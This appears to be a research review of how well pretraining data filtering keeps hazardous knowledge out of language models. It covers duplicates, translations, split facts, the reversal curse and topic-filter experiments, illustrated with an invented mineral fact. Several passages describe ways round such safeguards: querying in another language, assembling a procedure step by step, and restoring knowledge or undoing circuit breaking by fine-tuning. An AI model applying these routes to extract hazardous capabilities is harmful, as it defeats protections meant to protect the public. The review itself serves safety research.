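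They also labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the first model's judgments. The model recognized at least 96 percent of the equivalent pairs and wrongly flagged at most 5.5 percent of the unrelated ones. It more often missed pairs in which one task was only part of the other, at a rate of 30.4 percent for one benchmark and 16.5 percent for the other.

Every question in MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9 percent of the questions from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. Standard removal methods caught few of the confirmed duplicates. OpenAI's 50-character rule for GPT-4 caught 6.5 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.27 percent of the MBPP ones, while Olmo 3's method caught 5.8 and 0.1 percent. Combining 13-token matching with a Jaccard similarity threshold of 0.8 caught almost none. All the methods together caught 10.9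 percent for CodeForces and 0.57 percent for MBPP. Embeddings did better, but only 60 to 85 percent of the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were duplicates.

These results don't show how many rewordings a given hazardous document has. Flattening a list is a common exercise that thousands of programmers have written about independently. The definition of a semantic duplicate also includes examples that pose a more general task or supply the key idea. For MuSR, a benchmark of long murder mysteries, the researchers found no duplicates in the data they searched. A rare technical document could be more like MuSR than MBPP.

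### What training on the duplicates does

Spiesberger and colleagues then tested how much a model learns from semantic duplicates. They split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of the questions in one half, with worked solutions written by another model, and tested it on the original questions in both halves. For MuSR, they generated new stories from the same underlying logic, sometimes after changing details that did not affect the answer. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced categories such as colour with others such as shape.

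They also paired each benchmark with a control test, a different benchmark from a similar field, and gave the model both. A general improvement in reasoning should raise both scores.

| Benchmark and training data | Questions with duplicates in training | Other questions | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | 66.0% | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
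| MuSR, semantic duplicates with the most changes | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| MBPP, no fine-tuning | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| ZebraLogic, no fine-tuning | 36.9% | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |

The scores without fine-tuning cover the whole benchmark. On MuSR, semantic duplicates raised the score by up to 22 percentage points, as much as exact copies did. On the duplicated MBPP questions, they produced about half the gain that exact copies did, and on ZebraLogic they produced very little gain. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half of the benchmark. Training on texts that merely resembled the questions did not raise scores on any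 of the three benchmarks, so similarity of topic can't explain the gains.

The MuSR gain was just as large on questions whose duplicates the model had not trained on. The model can't have learned the answers to those questions, so it must have learned something about how to solve this kind of mystery. Its score on TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles used as a control, stayed flat. The researchers call this shallow generalization because the model improved across the whole benchmark but not on a related one.

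If that reading is right, a model trained on rewordings of a removed hazardous procedure might become better at that procedure and close variants without becoming more capable across the field. A developer would prefer this narrow gain to a broad one, but that wouldn't help if the developer wanted to keep out that particular skill.

However, the flat control is weak evidence, because Olmo 3 scored 28.3 percent on TrueDetective before the fine-tuning and random guessing gives about 24 percent. When a test is far too hard for a model, the score can stay flat even if the model has improved. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised the control score by almost 12 points, which suggests that the gain can be broad when the model can do the control test.

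A further experiment used a smaller dose of duplicates. From their search for MBPP duplicates, the researchers estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test question. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, including 500 semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes over the data, these models scored 13 to 17 points higher on the duplicated questions than models trained on clean data, and 10 to 11 points higher on the rest. For Olmo 3, part of the gap on the other questions came from a fall in the clean model's score. The dose was also realistic only by analogy, because the researchers took the rate from MBPP, whose exercises are very common, and applied it to MuSR, which has no natural duplicates.

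All of these experiments measured skill at solving problems, so they provide little evidence about isolated facts, such as the temperature at which velsite turns blue. They are more relevant to hazardous procedures, where a different document can describe the same steps.

### When does a translation carry a fact?

A translation is a harder case because most of its words differ from the original's. The first experiments seemed to show that facts cross between languages easily. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) translated three benchmarks into seven languages, trained two models on the translations until they had memorized them, and tested the models on the original English questions. One model, LLaMA3-8B, originally scored 63.8 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. It scored 80.6 percent after training on the Spanish translation,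 79.2 percent after the French, 71.1 percent after the Chinese and 66.2 percent after the Japanese. Training directly on the English questions gave 98.0 percent. Existing contamination tests, which depend on the wording, failed to detect nearly all of the models trained on translations.

The gains on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, were even larger. LLaMA3-8B's score rose from 42.0 percent to between 82 and 95 percent, depending on the language. But the model may have recognized the questions by their numbers, which look the same in most of the translations. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, some translations lowered the score, which the researchers attribute to poor translation. The results also show only what a translation can teach a model that memorizes it, because the researchers deliberately trained the model on each text far more intensively than ordinary pretraining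 usually would.

In the same month, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) reached the less worrying conclusion that models struggle to use knowledge from one language when answering in another. In *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, they tested 15 models on MMLU questions, with the questions and answer options translated into a random mixture of languages. GPT-4's score fell from 81.8 to 68.6 percent, and the other models' scores also fell.

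Part of this drop came from the strange format. The models tended to avoid an option in a foreign language even when it was correct, and translating a wrong option made them more accurate than they were in English. When the researchers gave GPT-4 five example questions in the same mixed format, its score rose to 77.7 percent, only 4 points below its original English score. Examples on the same subject may supply a little knowledge, but they mostly help the model handle the format.

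Chua and colleagues ran a more direct test that avoided mixed languages. They fine-tuned models on English text about Harry Potter and on English questions and answers about invented authors, then asked about both in five languages. The models still did best in English. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and Malkin (2025) looked for the same effect in knowledge from pretraining. They wrote questions about subjects that had a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages, and translated the questions into the other 11. The eight models struggled with the translations, even when they could answer well in the article's language.

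Both approaches leave some doubt about what the models trained on, because a fact without a Wikipedia article may still appear elsewhere on the web. Two studies from September 2026 removed this doubt by controlling the training data.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models from scratch on two languages in equal amounts. They added documents about 2,048 invented facts, such as what an imaginary company sells, and varied how often each fact appeared in each language, from never to 1,000 times. For a fact that appeared N_A times in language A and N_B times in language B, they fitted the model's accuracy on questions in language A with

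accuracy in A = α + β_A · N_A + β_B · N_B

Here β_A is the average gain from one more exposure in the language of the question, and β_B is the gain from one more exposure in the other language. The ratio β_B/β_A is the value of an exposure in the other language as a share of the value of one in the question's language. The researchers averaged this ratio over both directions.

In 360-million-parameter models, seeing a fact in the other language helped 0.9 percent as much as seeing it in the language of the question for English and Arabic, and 1.9 percent as much for English and Russian. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the figure was 5.9 percent. At the lowest rate, 1,000 Arabic pages about velsite would help a model answer an English question about as much as 9 English pages. At the highest rate, they would help about as much as 59. These page counts are approximate because they assume that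 every exposure to a fact adds the same amount, when later ones add less than the first, but the language barrier is clearly large.

To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their tokens. The word "degrees", for example, had one token number in the first copy and an unrelated number in the second. Almost nothing transferred between the copies. The researchers then made matching tokens share part of their embeddings, the numbers with which the model represents each token. A foreign exposure was worth 8.6 percent of a native one when 20 percent of the embedding was shared, and 82.7 percent when half was shared.

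This may explain why the languages in Yao and colleagues' experiment gave such different results. European languages, which share more tokens (pieces of words) with English, generally transferred more than Asian ones. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a similar pattern in pretraining, where there was more transfer among languages in the Latin script, and Ukrainian quickly caught up with Russian. The French translation of the velsite sentence contains the same name and number as the English original, whereas an Arabic page would normally have the name in Arabic letters. But sharing a rare name might not be enough, since Gaber and colleagues found that the benefit of shared tokens depends on how often they occur. They did not measure a pair of languages as close as English and French.

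### Filtering in only one language

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, came close to testing a one-language filter. They took a small model trained on English and continued training it on Persian text. They had removed 500 facts from the Persian text, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, but left the English text unchanged. They then checked whether the model gave the true version of a Persian sentence a higher probability than versions with other plausible answers.

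When the researchers removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject, most of the facts the model had learned in English did not transfer to Persian. A narrower filter, which removed only sentences that named both the subject and the answer, did not eliminate the knowledge. Such a filter would miss a page that mentions velsite in one sentence and continues, "It turns blue at 412 degrees."

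Whether a fact transferred between languages depended strongly on how often its subject appeared in the English data. Facts about subjects from the Persian-speaking world, which are rare in English text, hardly transferred, although those about the most frequent of these subjects did moderately well. Frequency didn't guarantee transfer, though. Since detailed hazardous information is also rare, it may transfer less often than facts about famous people.

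The model also appeared to transfer much more when Oji and colleagues replaced the plausible wrong answers with random ones. For example, it could often choose an Iranian city for a person with a Persian name without knowing the fact. Some of the apparent transfer in easier multiple-choice tests may come from clues like this.

These experiments suggest that facts are most likely to transfer between languages when the languages share a script and many tokens, the model is large, and the fact appears often in the training data or the model has memorized it. Transfer is least likely when the fact is rare and the languages share little vocabulary. The controlled studies used models of at most 7 billion parameters, so they don't show how much transfer to expect in a frontier model. Transfer increased with model size in Gaber and colleagues' results, which is a reason not to assume that a difference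 in language will keep a larger model from learning a fact.

A more serious weakness of an English-only filter is that users can ask in other languages. If the Russian pages about velsite remain, the model may fail a question about the temperature in English but answer it correctly in Russian. The user doesn't need to know Russian. Chua and colleagues found that general-purpose models translate almost as well as dedicated translation systems, at least between English and the four other European languages they tested, so one model could often translate the question, answer it and translate the answer back.

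An English-only filter can therefore look more successful than it is. If a model transfers little knowledge from Russian to English, it will score low on English test questions even though it has the knowledge. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) points out the opposite error, in which training on a translation can change a model's English performance while checks that look only for English wording find nothing. A developer has to filter and then test in every language that makes up a substantial part of the training data.

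### Training pipelines that make their own paraphrases

Language models now reword documents too. Allen-Zhu and Li recommended in 2023 that developers use small language models to rewrite important pretraining documents, so that the finished model could answer questions about them. They noted that the rewriting model doesn't need to have been trained on the facts, because it receives the document as input. According to Spiesberger and colleagues, synthetic data pipelines now often create semantic duplicates on purpose and at scale. Olmo 3's pretraining data contains relatively few such rewrites, so they expect duplicates to be more common in other developers' private datasets.

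Machine translation has the same effect across languages. For their Arabic text, Gaber and colleagues used a machine translation of FineWeb-Edu, an English collection of educational web pages. They left out the Arabic version of any page they used in English. A developer who combined the two collections without this step could remove a hazardous page from the English data and still train on its Arabic translation.

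Rewriting makes a filter's mistakes more harmful. Suppose a filter misses 10 percent of the pages that state the velsite fact, and the developer then rewrites every remaining page in five ways. Each missed page becomes six pages, with the kind of variety that raised the question-answering accuracy of Allen-Zhu and Li's models from 9.7 to 96.6 percent. The model could then learn to answer questions about a document it might otherwise only have memorized.

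The developer could instead filter after rewriting. If the filter had an independent 10 percent chance of missing each of the six versions, at least one would survive about 47 percent of the time, but all six would survive only once in a million. The average number of survivors would be 0.6 whether the developer filtered before or after rewriting, and 0.06 if the developer did both. In practice the errors would not be independent, because a filter that misses a page because of its unusual content will probably miss rewrites of it too. A second pass would still help with pages that the filter missed because of their wording, if it classifies each version by its content rather than by matching the original text.

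## Can a model assemble knowledge that no single document states?

Each copy, paraphrase or translation of the velsite sentence states the fact in one place, so a good enough filter could in principle find it. A model might also work out the temperature from documents that never state it, in any of three ways.

- **A split fact.** One document states that velsite turns blue at the melting point of orrin, and another states that orrin melts at 412 degrees.
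- **A pattern in many observations.** A hundred laboratory records each give the temperature and colour of one velsite sample, such as "405 degrees, white" or "431 degrees, blue". The colour must change somewhere between the hottest white sample and the coolest blue one. If the laboratories picked temperatures at random between 0 and 1,000 degrees, that gap would be about 20 degrees wide on average.
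- **A conclusion from general knowledge.** A textbook explains that minerals in a certain family turn blue at 100 times their density in grams per cubic centimetre. A table lists velsite in that family, with a density of 4.12. The number 412 need not appear anywhere in the training data.

### Inferring a city from its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could recover a censored fact from hints in other documents. They gave five large cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements about each city's distance and direction from known cities. One statement gave City 50337's distance from Sydney as 16,900 kilometres, which places it on a circle around Sydney. A second distance leaves at most two points where the circles cross, and a third usually settles which one is right. To make the task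 harder, the researchers left out known cities within 2,000 kilometres of each coded city and added random errors of up to 200 kilometres to the distances.

The training data never stated which city a code stood for, but GPT-3.5 named the city correctly 56 percent of the time on average, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked which of five foods was common in the city, it gave the right one an average probability of 57 percent, even though the wrong ones came from neighbouring countries. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5.

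A plausible explanation is that tying "City 50337" to what the model already knows about Paris lowers the loss on thousands of distances at once. The inference seems to have happened during training, because a GPT-3.5 model that had not trained on the statements did no better than the baseline when the researchers put up to 200 of them in its prompt.

The method failed for less famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models tended to answer Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. The researchers therefore used only very well-known cities in the main experiment. Every training example also included a large hint, an instruction explaining that the codes stood for real cities.

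Four other tasks gave mixed results. These are the results for GPT-3.5.

| What each training example contained | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One input and output of a named function | The formula, such as x + 14 | Right for most simple formulas, weaker on more complex ones |
| One flip of a named coin | Whether a biased coin favours one side 70 or 80 percent of the time | Preferred 80 percent whichever was true, but more strongly when it was true |
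| Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | Each hidden value | 80 percent average probability on the right value |
| Three inputs and outputs of one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions produced the data | Poor, but better than the baseline |

The coin task is the closest to the velsite records, because the model had to estimate a quantity from many noisy observations. Even an ideal statistician would need at least 122 flips to tell the two biases apart with 90 percent confidence. The models clearly learned something about the bias, since the researchers could tell from the probabilities which bias 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had trained on. But the models could not reliably state the bias. A model trained on velsite records might similarly shift its guesses towards the temperature, 412, without being able to state it.

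The models also saw far more evidence than scattered hints would normally provide. The researchers trained them on 5,045 statements about each city, with almost nothing else mixed in, and did not test how few would have been enough. They concluded that models at the time were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that newer models may be better at this.

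### Joining two facts learned separately

Models often fail to join two facts, even though this looks much easier than working out a location from thousands of distances. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 pairs of linked facts. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on questions and answers about the individual facts, with 30 wordings of each. For 450 of the pairs, they also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", to give the models practice at joining facts. Then they asked the combined question about the other 243 pairs.

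The models did well when they could write out the intermediate step, but all four performed at chance when they had to answer immediately, even though they could recall the individual facts. In further experiments with Llama 3 8B, the result depended on where the two facts came from.

| Source of the two facts | Accuracy without written-out steps |
|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuning documents | Chance level |
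| The same fine-tuning document | Above chance |
| The prompt | Above chance |
| One from fine-tuning and one from pretraining | About 20% |

The contrast between separate and shared documents also has some theoretical support. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves for a simplified case that a model that learns A → B and B → C separately cannot go directly from A to C. The paper notes that the model may be able to do so if both steps appear in the same training sequence.

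The last row of the table is the most worrying for a developer. If orrin were a common metal, the model would already have learned its melting point in pretraining. One sentence linking velsite to orrin might then be enough for the model to sometimes give the temperature without any visible reasoning.

The order of the layers that store two facts can't alone explain why a model that knows both facts completely fails to join them. A language model processes text through its layers in a fixed order, so to answer immediately, it has to retrieve "orrin" in an earlier layer and use it to retrieve "412" in a later one. If the facts were in random layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, and the model should sometimes succeed. Balesni and colleagues also forced the models to learn the facts in correctly ordered layers, and the models still failed. The researchers suggest that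 training on the first fact teaches a model to output the word "orrin", but not to represent orrin internally in the form it needs to look up the other fact. If the model writes the word down, it avoids this problem because it can then read the word as input.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives more direct evidence for this explanation. Shi taught models with 7 or 8 billion parameters new versions of real facts, such as that a person was now a citizen of Japan, and then asked questions such as who was head of state of that person's country. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered about 30 percent correctly, compared with 51 to 54 percent when the questions relied on the original facts. Shi then took a model's internal state when it reads "Japan" and inserted it into the middle layers at the point where the question refers to the person's country. In one model,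 this raised accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions to about 55 percent, from 21 to 28 percent depending on the training method. A training method designed to store new facts in this form raised accuracy on the main set of questions to between 62 and 71 percent.

Shi's new facts contradicted ones the models already knew, so the old answers may have interfered. A model learning about velsite for the first time would have no old answer. The 51 to 54 percent for original facts may also overstate how well the models reason. Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that a model can answer a two-step question correctly because the first name and the answer appeared together in training. A page that happens to mention velsite and 412 degrees in one paragraph could likewise let a model answer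 without combining separate facts.

Developers shouldn't rely on this weakness to keep split facts apart. Besides Shi's method, *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes a small change to the training data that overcame the failure in synthetic tests. The change added examples that map each linking item to itself, equivalent to "orrin is orrin".

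### The reversal curse

Whether a model can combine two fragments also depends on the order of the words in each. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each fact that all kept the name and description in the same order. After training on sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model gave the right name for 96.7 percent of the descriptions. When the training sentences put the name first, the model never gave the right name and assigned it no higher probability than a name picked at random from the training data.

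Models can reverse a fact if it is in the prompt, and training on both orders largely removes the reversal curse, according to *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026). However, *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) found that models whose training had mitigated the curse still seemed to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap in real knowledge. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not know what GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid revealing information about individuals.

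The two velsite fragments are in a convenient order, since one leads from velsite to orrin and the other from orrin to its melting point, 412 degrees. If the only source for that melting point were instead a list arranged by temperature, with the entry "412 degrees: orrin", a model asked about velsite would need to reverse the second fact as well as join it to the first.

### What reasoning models changed

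Most of these failures occurred when models had to answer immediately. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps first, so a user may be able to get an answer that combines facts from separate documents just by letting the model reason.

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash could combine facts it had learned in training. They fine-tuned it on documents about 350 invented categories, with facts like "dogs are a type of mammal" and "mammals are warm-blooded" but with made-up names. They then trained it to recall relevant facts in writing and reason from them, rewarding correct answers. On questions that required joining two facts, it did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt. The skill carried over to a second set of invented categories, on which the model had no reasoning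 practice. A model that has learned to recall and combine facts could therefore do the same with hazardous fragments, even if its developer never trained it to reason about them.

Reversals remained difficult. On the celebrity data from Berglund and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts per question. The reasoning model did better by listing names it had learned, recalling each one's description, and stopping when one matched, but its success rate on a single attempt was still low. This method also requires the model to guess the right name, which the researchers had made easier by training it to output random names from the dataset.

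Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Reversed questions were still harder for the models when they had to produce the answer themselves, but not when they could choose it from a list. Thinking before answering narrowed the gap. The reversal curse in these models therefore seems to be mainly a difficulty in recalling facts, and a user who already had a short list of possible answers might be able to get around it.

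These tests also give some evidence about whether models can draw conclusions from general knowledge. The researchers counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it in a context like the original Wikipedia page. When reasoning models could not answer a question immediately, thinking led to the right answer for 40 to 65 percent of stored facts but only 5 to 15 percent of the others. For facts that were not stored, the models had to reason from other knowledge or make an educated guess.

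Thinking therefore helped mostly by retrieving knowledge, which suggests that removing a fact from training can still make a difference to a reasoning model. But 5 to 15 percent is not a good estimate of how often a model could derive a hazardous fact. Many facts on Wikipedia link one name to another, such as a person to a birthplace, and can't be worked out by reasoning. A technical fact, however, may follow from general principles. For example, a reasoning model that knows the textbook rule and velsite's density can calculate the velsite temperature by multiplying 4.12 by 100.

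### Why a filter has no document to remove

When a hazardous fact is split across documents, the hazard comes from combining them. Even a human expert who reviewed the page about the metal orrin would have no reason to remove it, because the page is harmless on its own and useful to anyone who works with orrin.

Checking documents together is impractical at scale. C4 has too many pairs of documents to compare one by one, and nearly 8 septillion groups of three. Even if a developer could search all of these, they would still need a way to tell which implications are dangerous, because almost any group of technical pages implies something that none of them states.

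A developer who already knows the fact can work backwards from it to find the statements that imply it. Removing either link breaks the chain from velsite to orrin to 412, but the sentence linking velsite to orrin is the better one to remove because it has few other uses. The developer has to find every such chain, however. Velsite might also change colour at the boiling point of some other substance, and a model could then use pages about that substance to infer the fact.

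Observations are harder to remove because no single one is essential. If a filter removed 90 of the 100 velsite records at random, the average gap between the hottest white sample and the coolest blue one would grow from about 20 degrees to about 180. The model could still estimate the temperature, but much less precisely.

General knowledge is the hardest to filter. The textbook rule applies to every mineral in the family, and removing it would make the model worse at mineralogy as a whole. A topic filter could remove every page that mentions velsite, including the table with its density, but a user could look up the density and put it in the prompt.

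Conditions that help a model combine facts sometimes also help a filter catch them. Balesni and colleagues' models could join new facts without written-out reasoning when both were in the same document. A document containing both velsite fragments effectively states the temperature, so a filter that judges content could recognize it. The fragments hardest to catch are in separate documents, where a model is more likely to need written-out reasoning to join them.

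### Do long procedures assemble in the same way?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns short synthetic facts, and most of the answers are a single name or number. A practical procedure may have dozens of interdependent steps, and the quantities, conditions and order all have to be right. If a model had an independent 90 percent chance of inferring each of 20 missing steps correctly, it would get all 20 right about 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, that would rise to about 82 percent, so small improvements in reliability could matter a great deal.

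The steps of a real procedure depend on each other, which could help or hurt the model. An early error can spoil everything after it, whereas a model that understands the purpose of the procedure may notice and correct a step that doesn't fit. The experiments on joining two facts don't show which effect is stronger.

These experiments may also misrepresent how well models combine even short facts. Balesni and colleagues warn that a model can fail because researchers added the facts artificially, through fine-tuning, or succeed because it had memorized the answer. Facts from pretraining usually appear in many contexts, which may make them easier to combine than a few hundred invented ones.

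A user can also make the task easier by asking about one step at a time, so the model has to combine only a few facts for each answer. To do this, the user needs to know the steps and be able to recognize a wrong answer. An expert could do that much more easily than a novice, so scattered fragments may help people who already know most of a procedure more than people starting from nothing.

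## How much hazardous knowledge remains after filtering by topic?

A topic filter aims to remove every document about a subject, not just copies of listed documents. To keep a model from learning the velsite fact, a developer would remove every page about velsite, or even every page about minerals that change colour. The filter can catch a paraphrase without matching it to the original sentence, because the paraphrase is also about velsite. It also removes many harmless pages. No filter catches everything, so the amount of hazardous knowledge that remains depends on how much a model can learn from the pages the filter misses.

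### Knowledge and the number of supporting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy on a question depends on the number of training documents that support the answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 percent of trivia questions with around 10 supporting documents and more than 55 percent of those with around 10,000.

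When people answered a similar set of questions with the background text in front of them, they did best on the questions with the fewest documents. This suggests that the pattern doesn't arise simply because questions about obscure subjects are harder.

Between 10 and 10,000 documents, each tenfold increase added about 10 percentage points of accuracy on average. If the same relation held for removal, a filter that removed 90 percent of the pages about a well-known fact would lower accuracy by only about 10 points, and one that removed 99 percent would lower it by about 20. These estimates are rough at best, because the figures compare different facts with different numbers of supporting documents.

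Kandpal and colleagues also tested removal directly, starting with a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained on C4. They grouped trivia questions by their number of supporting documents, meaning documents that mention both the subject and the answer. They then chose 100 questions from each group, deleted all their supporting documents, and trained a second model on the remaining data. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many supporting documents, though part of the drop may come from training for 30 percent fewer steps. On questions with few supporting documents, both models did poorly and the removal made little difference.

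The deletion rule removed about 30 percent of C4 to target a few hundred trivia answers, because many documents mention both names for unrelated reasons. The researchers checked 300 matched documents by hand and found that only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

Detailed hazardous information is probably rare on the web, so a model might fail to learn much of it even without a filter. Developers can't count on this, because larger models in the same study learned more from the same number of documents, and current models are far more capable than BLOOM.

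### Removing a whole subject

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, is the most detailed public test of topic filtering in a language model. To avoid dangerous material, they tested for related knowledge as a proxy, using a public set of multiple-choice questions called WMDP-Bio. Experts wrote the questions to be related to biological threats but harmless in themselves.

The filter had two stages. In the first, rule-based stage, a language model extracted specialist terms from research papers on the subject, and the researchers kept 6,178 of them as a blocklist. Almost 92 percent of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the data. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents assessed the content of the rest, and some of them were returned to the data.

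The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. The "strong" filter used only the blocklist and removed every document it flagged. The "weak" filter did the same for the web text but added the classifier for the final 50 billion tokens. Even running both the blocklist and the classifier on all the data would have taken less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

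| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web documents removed | None | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Final-stage documents removed | None | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Proxy knowledge, completion | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Random guessing scores 25 percent on both proxy tests. In the completion test, the researchers present each of the four answers separately after the question. They compute the probability the model assigns to each, adjusted for length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice.

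The filtered models scored at or near chance on the completion test, but on multiple choice they still scored 9 or 10 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model. The multiple-choice results alone would suggest that the filters removed only about half of the knowledge.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment at Anthropic that used a classifier to remove harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Filtering reduced the model's margin over random guessing, measured by accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities, by 33 percent, leaving about two-thirds of it. The same calculation for O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice test gives reductions of 42 percent for the strong filter and 50 percent for the weak one. The experiments used different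 models, filters and questions, so these percentages don't show which filter was better.

### Knowledge or good guessing?

A model can score above chance on multiple choice without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer was right on 46 percent of the original WMDP-Bio questions. They also gave the answer options without the questions to three other language models, which chose correctly between 50 and 55 percent of the time.

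To control for guessing, the researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly this way. The remaining 868 make up the multiple-choice test in the table. On the 405 guessable questions, the unfiltered model scored 73 percent, and the filtered models still scored 49 and 57 percent.

This control leaves some clues in the answers. Llama 3.3 70B, the best guesser, chose correctly on 54.67 percent of the full set without seeing the questions, or about 696 of 1,273. Without the 405 excluded questions, it has about 291 correct answers out of 868, or 34 percent. The filtered models scored 34 and 35 percent on the same 868 questions. They are much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B and may be worse at guessing, but their margin over chance could come largely from clues in the answers.

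The filters might also have lowered the scores by removing practice with multiple-choice questions. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues gave an unfiltered and a filtered model about 99,000 additional practice examples, screened with the blocklist. Both models improved by about 2 points and the gap remained, so most of the gap probably reflects missing knowledge.

### Does the knowledge stay out?

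O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about the subject. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with the best existing safeguards added after pretraining withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly weakened circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its processing of a subject, but it did not change the filtered models' proxy scores.

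The researchers don't claim this would stop a determined attacker. Someone who can run a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers expect suitable training text to be harder to obtain than the extra computation, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce and real hazardous material could require scarcer expertise.

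Filtered models can still use information supplied in a prompt. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Adding circuit breaking made the models resist answering even when the prompt included the relevant abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning when the prompt also supplied the text.

How much this weakens the case for filtering depends on where the information comes from. If a model can find a hazardous page with a search tool, the user could probably find and read it too, so the model may add little. A model could help more by explaining a difficult document that the user already has.

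The results also apply to knowledge more than to behaviour. Other researchers have found that filtering toxic text sometimes makes models easier to push into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, whereas a model can behave badly without any precise knowledge. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes experiments that removed the 10 percent of fine-tuning documents that attribution methods ranked as most influential on a behaviour. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing the same number at random.

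### The effect of filter misses

O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98 percent of the labelled test documents about the target subject. Only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were about that subject, so it also removed a lot of harmless text.

The true miss rate on web pages may be higher than 2 percent. Many of the test documents were scientific papers like those the blocklist's terms came from, or machine-written lectures, exams and articles based on such papers. The researchers also included real web pages, but chose them from pages the blocklist had already flagged, so these pages can be used to find harmless text flagged by mistake but not hazardous text that the blocklist misses.

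In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 64 million parameters on simple stories in English and Spanish. They treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove and varied the share of Spanish text that the filter missed. The filtered models' loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a little got through, meaning they predicted Spanish text better. A filter that missed 1 percent would leave about 7 million of the full dataset's roughly 720 million Spanish tokens.

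Selective gradient masking is an alternative to filtering that keeps the hazardous text in the training data but is meant to confine what the model learns from it.

1. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as belonging to that subject, only the reserved part changes.
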